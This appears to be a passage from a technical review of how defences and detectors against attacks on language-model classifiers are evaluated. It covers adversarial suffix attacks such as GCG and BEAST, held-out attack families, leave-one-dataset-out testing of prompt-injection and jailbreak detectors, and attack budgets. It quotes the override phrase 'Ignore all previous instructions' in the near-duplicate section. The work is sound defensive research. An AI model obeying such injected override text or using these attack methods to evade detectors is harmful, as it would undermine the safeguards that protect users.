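- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. It keeps seven candidate strings, extends each with seven different tokens proposed by a small language model, and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49.

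Howe and colleagues built classifiers from Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The tasks included filtering spam and classifying film reviews. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 training texts, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from benign data. When they trained on the GCG attack, its success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

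This robustness also held when GCG ran for 128 search steps, twice the most it had used in training. It carried over to BEAST at every model size, and was still improving when training stopped. BEAST differs from GCG in using longer strings, more natural tokens and no gradients. But the result is weaker evidence of general robustness than these differences suggest, because BEAST is the weaker attack and Howe and colleagues ran it with a smaller search than its inventors used.

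Robustness transferred much less well from a weak attack to a strong one. Training small models on RandomToken cut GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Training on GCG itself had cut its success rate to below 5% for models of every size.

The difference between model sizes is hard to interpret because GCG initially succeeded almost every time against the small models, which left them more room to improve. Howe and colleagues suspect that a simple rule for recognising odd endings is enough to bring GCG's success rate down from nearly 100%, but that getting it below 50% takes something more sophisticated.

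RandomToken and GCG both add 10 unrestricted tokens in the same place, and differ only in how they search for them. GCG and BEAST have less in common, yet robustness transferred better from GCG to BEAST than from RandomToken to GCG. A held-out attack therefore needs to be strong as well as different. Someone who trains on the strongest available attack and holds out weaker ones will probably find good transfer, even if the defence has learned little that generalises.

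Researchers can guard against this by reporting each attack's success rate against the undefended classifier. If the training attack fools that classifier on 95% of texts and the held-out attack on only 40%, a low success rate for the held-out attack after training is weak evidence that the defence works on new attacks.

Howe and colleagues also trained models on GCG strings placed at the end of the text, then tested them by running GCG with the string inserted 90% of the way through or at the beginning. With the string at 90%, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. With the string at the beginning, robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size.

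One possible explanation is that the models had learned to give less weight to strange tokens near the end of a text. A small model may have tied this rule closely to the exact position, and a large one more loosely, but in neither case would the rule help at the start. The result for the start of the text comes from a single random seed. This test took much more computation because a language model can reuse its earlier computations when only the end of a text changes, but must process the whole text again when the start changes.

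Transfer also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, resisted the string at 90% on spam but not on Harmless, a harder task based on people's comparisons of chatbot replies. Testing on spam alone would have overstated how widely the training helped.

### Detectors tested on attacks they had not trained on

Researchers tried to answer the same question about detectors of altered text in several papers from 2022 and 2023. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained two detectors, a linear model and an ensemble of decision trees, on the attacks in the TCAB collection. The detectors used surface features of the text, the probability of each word according to a language model, and the internal activity of the attacked classifier.

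They left out one attack at a time, choosing three of the eleven for this test:

- Pruthi, which misspells words;
- FasterGenetic, which replaces words;
- VIPER, which swaps characters for ones that look similar.

The linear detector averaged 82% accuracy and the tree ensemble 86% on equal numbers of altered and benign texts, where guessing would give 50%.

The training data still contained attacks similar to each one left out. With Pruthi left out, the detectors could still learn about misspellings from DeepWordBug and TextBugger, and two other genetic attacks remained when FasterGenetic was left out. The averages therefore mostly measure how well the detectors catch a new attack that makes a kind of edit already seen in training.

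The averages also hide some poor results. The tree ensemble had the better average, but on news comments altered by VIPER it was right only 66.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the linear detector. On film reviews altered by VIPER, the tree ensemble was right 87.4% of the time and the linear detector 66.4%.

Xie and colleagues ran another test in which the attacks were familiar but the classifier they targeted did not appear in the training data. The average accuracies, 85% and 87%, were only slightly higher than with a left-out attack, but the lowest single result was much higher, at 80.1% compared with 66.1%.

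The detector in *TextShield* measures saliency, which is how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in each word. Attacks target words that influence the output, so altered texts may have unusual saliency patterns. The detector computes saliency in four ways, feeds each result to a small neural network and combines the networks' outputs. Half of its training sentences were benign and half were adversarial, with the adversarial half split equally among the three training attacks.

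Averaged over three datasets, the detector's F1 was 92.0% on the genetic algorithm, 91.0% on the improved version, 92.2% on PWWS and 96.4% on TextFooler. If having a near-copy in the training data had helped a great deal, the two genetic attacks should have been the easiest to detect. Their scores were the lowest, which is mildly reassuring about this overlap. But all four attacks replace words, so these scores don't measure how well the detector handles misspellings or inserted strings. Finding out how much accuracy was lost by leaving one attack out would also require a detector trained on all four.

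An earlier detector, WDR (word-level differential reaction), looks at how the classifier's raw outputs change when someone alters the input. *TextShield* quotes detection rates from WDR's own paper of 86.2% to 97.5%, depending on the attack and dataset. WDR did much worse in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023), where its best results were on TextFooler and PWWS, averaging 75%. Differences in the datasets, the versions of the attacks or the detector's training data could have contributed. A published detection rate may therefore not hold even for attacks with the same names.

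IT-DT, an early version of a system now called Alert-ME, detects altered texts and then tries to replace the suspicious words. If it can't repair a text, it may flag the text for a person. Sabir and colleagues trained the detector on six attacks and tested the system on a seventh, A2T, to represent a "zero-day" attack, meaning one that defenders don't yet know about. The system's median accuracy on A2T was 87%.

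However, A2T was a fairly familiar kind of attack. It uses the classifier's gradients to find important words, replaces them with neighbours in a word embedding, and checks part of speech and sentence similarity. Apart from the gradients, this is close to TextFooler, one of the training attacks. The system also did slightly worse on BAE (86%), which it had trained on, than on A2T.

The 87% should also be read with care because Sabir and colleagues count a text as a success if the final label is right, or if it is wrong but the system has flagged the text for a person. By this measure, a system that flagged every text would score 100%. Flags probably account for only a few points of the 87%, since the median share of correct final labels was above 80% for every attack. Still, a paper should report correct labels and flagged texts separately, because someone has to spend time on each flagged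 text.

Biswas's more recent tests of prompt-injection detectors cover more varied attacks. But other organisations had trained those detectors, so the results show where the detectors fail, but not whether they fail because those attacks were left out of training. To find that out, researchers have to control the training data, as Howe and colleagues did.

### Leaving out one attack family at a time

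A leave-one-attack-family-out test makes the held-out attacks differ from the training attacks in a planned way. A family is a group of attacks that make similar changes in similar places. The test could go like this:

1. Sort the attacks into families before seeing any results.
2. Leave out one family. Train the defence on attacks from the others, but keep one of those back for choosing the settings.
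3. Run every attack in the left-out family afresh against the finished classifier, using new texts.
4. Repeat until each family has been left out once.
5. Report the score for each family, the average, the worst score and the clean accuracy, next to the same figures for an undefended classifier.

Some attacks belong to more than one family. TextBugger, for example, misspells some words and replaces others. Researchers should remove it from the training data when they test on either family, since the defence could otherwise learn the left-out kind of edit from it.

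Researchers also have to choose the settings again for each left-out family. If they tune once on all the attacks and then retrain with one family missing, that family has already influenced the settings. With four families and five candidate settings, this takes at least 20 training runs. A researcher who can't do that many could fix the settings in advance, which keeps the left-out family from influencing them but may understate how well the defence can work.

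For a detector, the score would be the share of attacks it finds at a fixed false positive rate. The left-out attack family must not influence the threshold either.

Suppose a researcher compares two defences on four families. The numbers here are made up and show adversarial accuracy in percent.

| Family left out | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced with synonyms | 20 | 52 | 44 |
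| Words replaced with a language model's suggestions | 25 | 50 | 43 |
| Misspellings | 22 | 54 | 41 |
| Inserted strings | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Average | 20.5 | 43 | 41 |
| Worst family | 15 | 16 | 36 |

Defence A has the better average, but it does almost nothing against inserted strings. An attacker who can choose freely will use inserted strings, and B classifies more than twice as many texts correctly as A does against them. The average is the better guide only if the user knows roughly how often each attack family will occur and has reason to think that attackers won't switch to whatever works.

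The average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the researcher includes. If the test had seven synonym attacks with the same scores, and one attack from each other family, the average over all ten attacks would be 48.4% for A and 42.8% for B. A's lead would grow from 2 points to 5.6, although the added attacks gave no new information. Averaging within each family first avoids this, but the result still depends on how the researcher groups attacks into families. Putting both kinds of word replacement into one family would give averages of about 40.3% for A and 40.2% for B, if retraining with both left out did not change the scores.

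A defence's gain over the undefended classifier is worth looking at as well as its final score, because accuracy can be lowest on one attack and the gain smallest on another. B's accuracy is lowest on inserted strings, but its smallest gain, 18 points, is on words suggested by a language model.

The test produces four versions of each defence, each trained without one of the four attack families. Before deploying a defence, its owner would normally train it on all four. That final version should do better on these families, but no unfamiliar family is left to test it on. The table is therefore evidence about the training method, and the final classifier needs its own test on the known attacks to check that nothing went wrong.

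### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

The worst score in such a table, like any score under attack, covers only attacks that have already been invented and that the researcher chose to include. A fifth family of attacks could still reduce B's accuracy to zero.

Testing on more attack families would make the evidence stronger, but the average result still would not predict how well the defence will work against new attacks, because published attacks are not a random sample of possible ones. Researchers often build a new attack by changing one part of an old one, and they tend to test with attacks that are available in a software library. Real attackers also choose what to try next based on what has failed.

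The experiments with inserted strings show how a list of attacks can mislead. If Howe and colleagues had tested their large spam classifiers only with a longer GCG search, with BEAST, and with strings 90% of the way through the text, they could reasonably have concluded that robustness was general, because it carried over in all three cases. It failed only when they put the string at the beginning. An attacker who knew that the training strings had all been at the end might have tried the beginning first, and people who design adaptive attacks deliberately use this kind of knowledge.

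A paper can still make a useful claim if it names the attack families tested. For defence B, the claim would be that the training method kept at least 36% accuracy under each of four named families when that family was left out of training and tuning. The test can't support the much broader claim that the defence is "robust to unseen attacks".

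## Testing on data sources left out of training

Detectors of malicious prompts usually learn from a pool of public datasets, each with its own subjects and layout. If the test texts come from the same datasets, a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from, even if it hasn't learned what makes a text an attack.

### Learning the source instead of the attack

Suppose a researcher trains a detector to flag attempts to misuse a chatbot, using 1,000 benign emails and 1,000 malicious prompts that ask the chatbot to play a role. The detector can classify all 2,000 texts correctly by flagging everything that isn't an email. This is much easier to learn than recognising misuse, because emails have greetings and subject lines. A feature that predicts the label only because of how someone put the data together, such as whether a text is an email, is called a shortcut.

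A random split can't reveal the shortcut. If the researcher keeps 20% of the pool for testing, that portion also consists of benign emails and malicious role-play prompts, so a detector that only recognises emails scores 100%. Cross-validation has the same problem. It divides the pool into, for example, five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, but all five contain the same two kinds of text. Adding 10,000 more texts from the same two sources wouldn't help either.

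The detector fails on kinds of text missing from its training data. It misses an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, and it flags a child's request for the chatbot to play a pirate.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset.

Testing on a left-out data source requires more than two datasets. Suppose the researcher adds a third dataset of emails that contain malicious instructions. A detector trained on the first two that had only learned to treat emails as benign would catch nothing in the third. If the researcher instead trained and tested it on a random split of all three, it could still do well, for example by using slight differences in layout between the malicious and benign emails.

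The left-out dataset must not influence the settings or the threshold either. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) keeps each left-out source out of training, calibration and validation.

### Fomin's comparison on 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how much difference the split makes. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells AI security products. The study pools 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, five of the resulting 17 were entirely benign, six were entirely malicious and six were mixed.

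The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the 4,096 activations in the model's last layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then learned one weight for each activation.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test portions of six of the datasets. It fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. The chance that a random benign text scores higher than a random attack therefore rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%.

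| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The scores for the smallest model give a gap of 16.9, so one of its figures must be slightly wrong. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin also chose the layer with the best accuracy on the left-out datasets, which may make the gaps slightly too small.

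Pooling the scores could also exaggerate the gaps between the cross-validation AUROCs and those on left-out datasets. AUROC can't be calculated for an entirely malicious dataset, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the runs. Each left-out dataset is scored by a different classifier, and a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. These differences can lower the pooled AUROC even if every classifier ranks its own texts well. They matter less in cross-validation, where the five classifiers train on very similar data.

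Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling, but accuracy depends on the threshold, which was 0.5. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on the six datasets with official test portions.

| Dataset | Test texts from a familiar source | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
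| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test portion has only 116 texts. But four of the six drops are over 16 points, which is far too large for sampling error. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the largest drop, on jayavibhav, because the best possible threshold would have raised F1 by less than a point.

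Results on one left-out dataset are a poor guide to results on another. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also varied by model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Evidence for shortcuts

Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a text came from. It was right for 89.1% of texts when it used the same activations as the detector, and for 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right about 5.6% of the time.

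Fomin then measured how much the detector's weights depend on single datasets. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the detector trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i. Then

retention of feature j = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its value was below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

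Neither result shows that shortcuts cause the gap. Datasets about different subjects are easy to tell apart, whether or not the detector uses the differences. A feature that recognises a genuine type of attack will also lose weight if the only dataset containing that attack is left out of training. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features found for Llama, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features taking over their role, and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

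### Shortcuts or missing examples

Leaving out a dataset may remove the only training examples of some attack, so even a detector that used no shortcuts could do worse. To see how much this matters, Fomin also left whole categories of text, such as harmful requests, out of training. The figures are accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
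|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign texts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Examples from a related dataset help with harmful requests, since accuracy fell by 26.5 points without them. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the other datasets in the category hardly helped. Either the detector had learned features specific to each dataset, or the datasets contain quite different attacks under the same heading. The indirect injections, for instance, appear in emails, tables, code and tool outputs. But accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were left out as well, which missing examples can't explain.

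When a dataset has only one label, a classifier can take the simplest shortcut and infer the label from the source. This can't explain the whole gap, because the weighted average gap was still 12.5 points over five mixed datasets, which contain both labels, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. But one of the five is 91% malicious, and a mixed dataset can have its own shortcuts if its benign and malicious examples come from different places. Datasets may also use different definitions of malicious. Fomin's gap is good evidence that performance drops on new sources, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

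In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts more directly. They trained probes on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests, the probes correctly accepted 82.7% to 100% of them. Missing attack examples can't explain the errors, because the probes wrongly flagged harmless text that has the form of familiar attacks.

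In that experiment, as in the email example, every training dataset had only one label. The experiment shows that probes learn shortcuts from such data, but not how much shortcuts contribute in Fomin's larger pool.

Wang and colleagues found a drop on new sources before Fomin did. Their probes scored at least 98.8% on texts from familiar datasets, but caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench's requests when trained on a different set of attacks. Missing examples may well have contributed to the drop, since each probe was trained on only one malicious dataset. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored above 95% in most tests on familiar sources, so a near-perfect score on those tests doesn't show that a detector understands harm.

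The false alarms in *PIDS-Bench* also had more than one cause. They were more closely related to instruction-like wording than to the source of the prompt, but the source had a smaller, separate effect.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train features from which a second classifier can't tell the dataset | +0.4 |
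| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets as much total weight as large ones | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance benign and malicious texts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to closing the gap. The most informative result came from removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing overall. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help identify attacks, so removing them also destroys useful information. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of the first remedy might do more.

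In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of Zenity added a short instruction after each prompt asking the language model to classify it, and ran the probe at the end of that instruction. They compared each left-out dataset's attacks with the same benign texts, which makes the results easier to compare between datasets. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. For Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

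Better training data may help more than new ways of weighting the old data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) adds a clean twin for many of the attacks in its training data, with the same tool output in the same position but no injection, so the detector can no longer use position or content to guess the label. The share of clean twins that it wrongly flagged fell from 59% to 17%, and from 39% to 6% in applications new to it. However, in the new applications it also caught fewer of the attacks written as plain text, 58% compared with 89% before.

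### Released detectors on unfamiliar sources

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three existing detectors: Prompt-Guard-2, the safety classifier LlamaGuard, and Llama-3.1-8B itself when asked whether a prompt was safe. Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each detector's false positive rate. Each cell gives the other detector's detection rate, then the probe's rate on left-out datasets, in percent.

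| Attack | Prompt-Guard-2 (0.4% false alarms) | LlamaGuard (3.0%) | Llama as judge (4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 / 45.8 | 97.4 / 63.9 | 85.8 / 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 / 20.4 | 28.9 / 55.6 | 60.0 / 62.7 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 / 20.5 | 27.4 / 60.4 | 7.1 / 64.9 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 / 11.5 | 15.2 / 54.1 | 31.8 / 63.4 |

The paper's introduction says that probes lead all three released detectors on indirect injections at equal false positive rates. The table contradicts this for Prompt-Guard-2, which caught almost twice as many as the probe, though the probe led the other two by a wide margin. The developers of the released detectors may also have trained them on some of these datasets, while the probe was never trained on the left-out dataset.

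Two other detectors failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections, with 4.2% false alarms. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of benign texts.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, independently found the same kind of inconsistency by testing 15 released detectors without retraining them. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, catching 95.1% of them at a 1% false positive rate. On AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with tools for email and banking, it caught 2.1%. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were practically unrelated (rank correlation 0.01).

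PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 texts from BIPIA, which explains its high score there. They also contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both of Liu's simulated assistants, had trained on injections inside documents and tool outputs. A search of its injection data found none of the benchmarks' attacks. So training on texts of the right form seems to matter more than training on the same attack wording.

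*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the safety classifier Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts but only 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. But the purpose of the new prompts is better disguised, so they may simply be harder.

### One threshold for every dataset

Developers can make a detector look better by choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) avoid this in *Gate AI*, their evaluation of Gate, a detector from their own company, Constellation Network. They tested Gate on 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks, using a single threshold throughout. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the combined texts with at most 1% false alarms. Gate caught 95.4% of attacks overall, and 92.7% when every benchmark counted equally.

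With the single threshold, Gate's F1 on BIPIA was 80.2%. It rose to 91.9% when Goehausen and Sousa chose a threshold for that benchmark alone to match a competitor's false positive rate.

However, these scores come from a random split, so Gate had trained on texts from every benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa ran leave-one-dataset-out testing only as a separate check, where Gate scored far below the average on ilion-bench. They attribute this to the benchmark's role-playing structure. The random-split scores therefore don't show how well the threshold would work on a new source.

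Another of their checks can't detect leakage between training and test data. They shuffled the correct labels, scored Gate's existing predictions against them, and took the chance-level result as evidence that there was no leakage. But any fixed set of predictions would score at chance level against shuffled labels. The check requires retraining a detector on shuffled labels, which their software supports but they didn't do in this test.

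Fomin reports accuracy on each dataset when it is left out of training, using the same threshold of 0.5 for all of them. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset and 0.73 for jayavibhav. On BIPIA, F1 was 17 points lower at 0.5 than at the best threshold.

### Near-duplicates between training and test data

People copy popular attack prompts from one dataset to another and change a few words. Even in leave-one-dataset-out testing, a detector may therefore recognise a test text because it was trained on a near-copy from another dataset.

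Exact copies are easy to find by comparing texts after removing differences in capitals and spacing. For near-copies, Goehausen and Sousa break each text into overlapping runs of five characters and compare the two sets of runs:

overlap = number of runs in both texts / number of different runs in either text

The method treats two texts as near-duplicates if their five-character runs have an overlap of about 0.8 or more. "Ignore all previous instructions" has 28 such runs. Changing "all" to "any" replaces six of them, so the two versions share 22 of 34 distinct runs. That is an overlap of 0.65, so the method misses the match. In a 500-character prompt, the same change would leave an overlap of about 0.98. The method therefore works much better for long prompts than for short ones.

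It also misses paraphrases, so *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) uses two measures. One is the share of left-out prompts that have a run of 13 words in common with the training data. The other turns every prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and finds the training prompt most similar to each left-out prompt.

In an ordinary split, researchers can keep near-copies in the same portion of the data. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) does this when choosing the threshold for its own detector. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers need to delete any training text that closely matches a left-out text. Searching for these matches can also turn up copies with opposite labels in different datasets, and someone then has to correct the labels by hand.

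In Fomin's pool, 10.5% of texts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these texts were benign, so copied attacks did not inflate the detection rates. The benign copies may have made the scores on left-out benign datasets slightly too high, and Fomin expects deleting them to widen the gap. Biswas found no near-duplicates between the sources in his tests.

Removing duplicates is no substitute for leaving the whole dataset out of training. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, but none from the test half. PIGuard's detection rate was still 95.1% on the test half alone, compared with 97.9% on both halves together. The same process had generated both halves and placed them in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, so the test attacks were similar to those in PIGuard's training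 data.

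## Attack budget, valid edits and statistical uncertainty

An attack that searches for longer usually makes the classifier mislabel more texts, so adversarial accuracy can fall a lot without any change to the classifier. The score also depends on which edits the attack may make and how many texts the researcher tests.

### How the search settings change the score

The query budget is the number of times the attack may query the classifier for each text. Its effect is easiest to see with RandomToken, because every query is a new random draw. Suppose each draw fools an undefended classifier with probability 1%, and a defence cuts this to 0.1%. If each draw succeeds with probability p, all q draws fail with probability (1 − p)^q. For a classifier that labels every text correctly before the attack, this gives the following adversarial accuracies, in percent.

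| Queries per text | No defence | Defence | Apparent gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 90.5 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two classifiers are the same in every row, but a researcher who stops at 100 queries would report a gain of 54 points, while one who stops at 10,000 would report none. It is more useful to report that the attacker needs about ten times as many queries against the defended classifier to reduce accuracy to any given level.

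A wider search can also find attacks that a narrower one misses. TextFooler keeps only one version of the text at each step. Suppose a sentiment classifier is 90% confident in the correct label. One synonym for the first word lowers this to 70%, and another lowers it to 75%. TextFooler keeps the first synonym, and the best swap for the second word then lowers confidence to 60%, so the attack fails. With the other synonym, the same swap might have lowered it to 45% and flipped the label. A beam search can find this combination because it keeps several of the best versions at each step.

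A restart runs the search again from another random starting point, or tries the words in another order, and the text counts as broken if any run succeeds. Restarts only help if the search involves randomness, since otherwise every run makes the same choices.

The attack also needs a stopping rule. A greedy attack that changes each word at most once stops when it runs out of words, even if most of its queries are left. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the limit for a news story of average length was 2,200 queries, but TextFooler used only 419 on average against FreeLB++, the defence that did best under that attack. A higher limit would probably have changed little, but a wider search or random restarts might still have broken the 51.5% of texts that survived.

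### Accuracy at several budgets

Because one budget can exaggerate a defence's benefit and another can hide it, researchers need to plot adversarial accuracy over a range of budgets. Howe and colleagues plotted attack success rate this way for their spam filters and other classifiers. The rate rose smoothly as the attack got more computing power, both for undefended classifiers and after adversarial training. On the spam task, an attack with enough computing power to succeed half the time against undefended Pythia models succeeded less than 10% of the time after a small amount of adversarial training. But the success rate against the trained models was still rising with budget, so a low rate at one budget is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with more computing power.

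Howe and colleagues also measured how much more computing power an attacker needs when the defender uses more. For every Pythia model they studied on the spam task, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. Larger models were harder to attack for the same relative effort. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested.

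*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026) shows that testing with a single small attack budget can be very misleading. The paper tests an attack on a retriever, a model that scores how well passages match a search query. The attack edited an irrelevant passage by inserting, deleting or swapping characters and by duplicating, deleting or swapping words, and it succeeded if the passage ranked first. The table gives its success rates against the ordinary retriever and against one trained on the same kinds of edit.

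| Search | Ordinary retriever | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 versions kept, 8 variants of each, up to 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 versions kept, 16 variants of each, up to 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training seems to prevent nearly nine out of ten successful attacks with the small search, but it prevents about two in ten with the large one, which can examine 16 times as many candidates.

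The large budget can also hide a real improvement. When the attack used gradients to choose which tokens to replace, it succeeded every time against both the ordinary retriever and one trained with four methods combined, but it took an average of 16.2 steps against the first and 24.2 against the second. Tamber and colleagues report steps alongside success rates for this reason. However, they count every failed attempt as 512 steps, so when many attempts fail, the average depends on where they set the limit. A median would avoid this as long as more than half of the attempts succeed.

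One attack run can often supply the whole curve of accuracy against query budget. If the researcher records the query at which each text is first misclassified, the accuracy at any smaller budget is the share of texts still classified correctly after that many queries. This works only if the total budget doesn't affect the order in which the attack tries its edits. Changing how many versions of a text the attack keeps requires a new run.

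The horizontal axis should measure the resource that limits the attacker. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attack steps, but each step took more computing power on a larger model. Computing power is therefore the better unit when the attacker runs a copy of the model, and the number of queries is better when the attacker uses a commercial service.

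### Testing the attack itself

In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check for weak attacks on image classifiers. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then see whether the attack can find it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted distance from the original and some exactly at the limit.
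2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. Check that the new layer separates the groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. Every copy at the limit is now a permitted image that gets a different label from the original.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation against this altered classifier and record whether it finds any image with the other label.
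5. Run a random search with about as many queries, to see how hard the test is.

All the earlier layers stay in place, so anything in them that obstructs the attack still does. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images and applied the test to 13 published defences. The original evaluations of 11 of them failed.

In the worst case, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. The cause was a bug that let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. Fixing the bug and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 raised the test score to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to about 1%.

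The 11 failures in 13 show that the test detects many evaluations known to be bad. They do not estimate how often evaluations go wrong in general, because researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences before this study.

The test doesn't catch every flawed evaluation. One passed even though its attack pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label, and so sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. This mistake had no effect in the test because the altered classifier starts with no errors. In another case the test was too easy, since random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences in question. Even better attacks may exist in those cases.

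Detectors need a second test because an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the first one if the detector rarely flags anything in the altered task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also reverse the goal and require the attack to find an image that the detector does flag. One published attack scored 26% on the first test and 63% on the second. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

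For illustration, a version for text might use a sentence in which ten words have four permitted synonyms each, and let the attack change up to three words. There are 120 ways to choose three words and 64 ways to replace them, so 7,680 versions have exactly three changes. The simplest test would pick one of these at random and make the classifier mislabel it. But the confidence scores would not indicate which version was planted, so even a good attack would find it only by luck, with at most about a 2.6% chance in 200 queries.

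A fairer test would follow the image version more closely. The researcher would train a new last layer to separate versions with at most one change from a few dozen versions with three, so that confidence can shift gradually as the attack gets closer. The researcher would then run the attack with the settings used in the real evaluation. The attack would pass if it found a mislabelled version for 98 of 100 sentences and random search found one for only 10. If the figures were 40 and 35, the attack's failure to break the real classifier would be very little evidence that the classifier is robust.

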